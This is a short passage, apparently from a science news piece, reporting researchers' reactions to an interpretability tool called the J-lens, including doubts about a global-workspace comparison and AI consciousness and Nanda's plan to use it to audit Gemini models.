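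Among the other commentators, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, question how far the comparison goes. They accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single workspace. The lens selects directions for their broad effects on the output, which they might have without sharing any mechanism. The four are also highly uncertain about whether the model has subjective experiences, a question on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

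Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. He offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. He plans to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models, mainly to suggest explanations that investigators might not have considered. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms.
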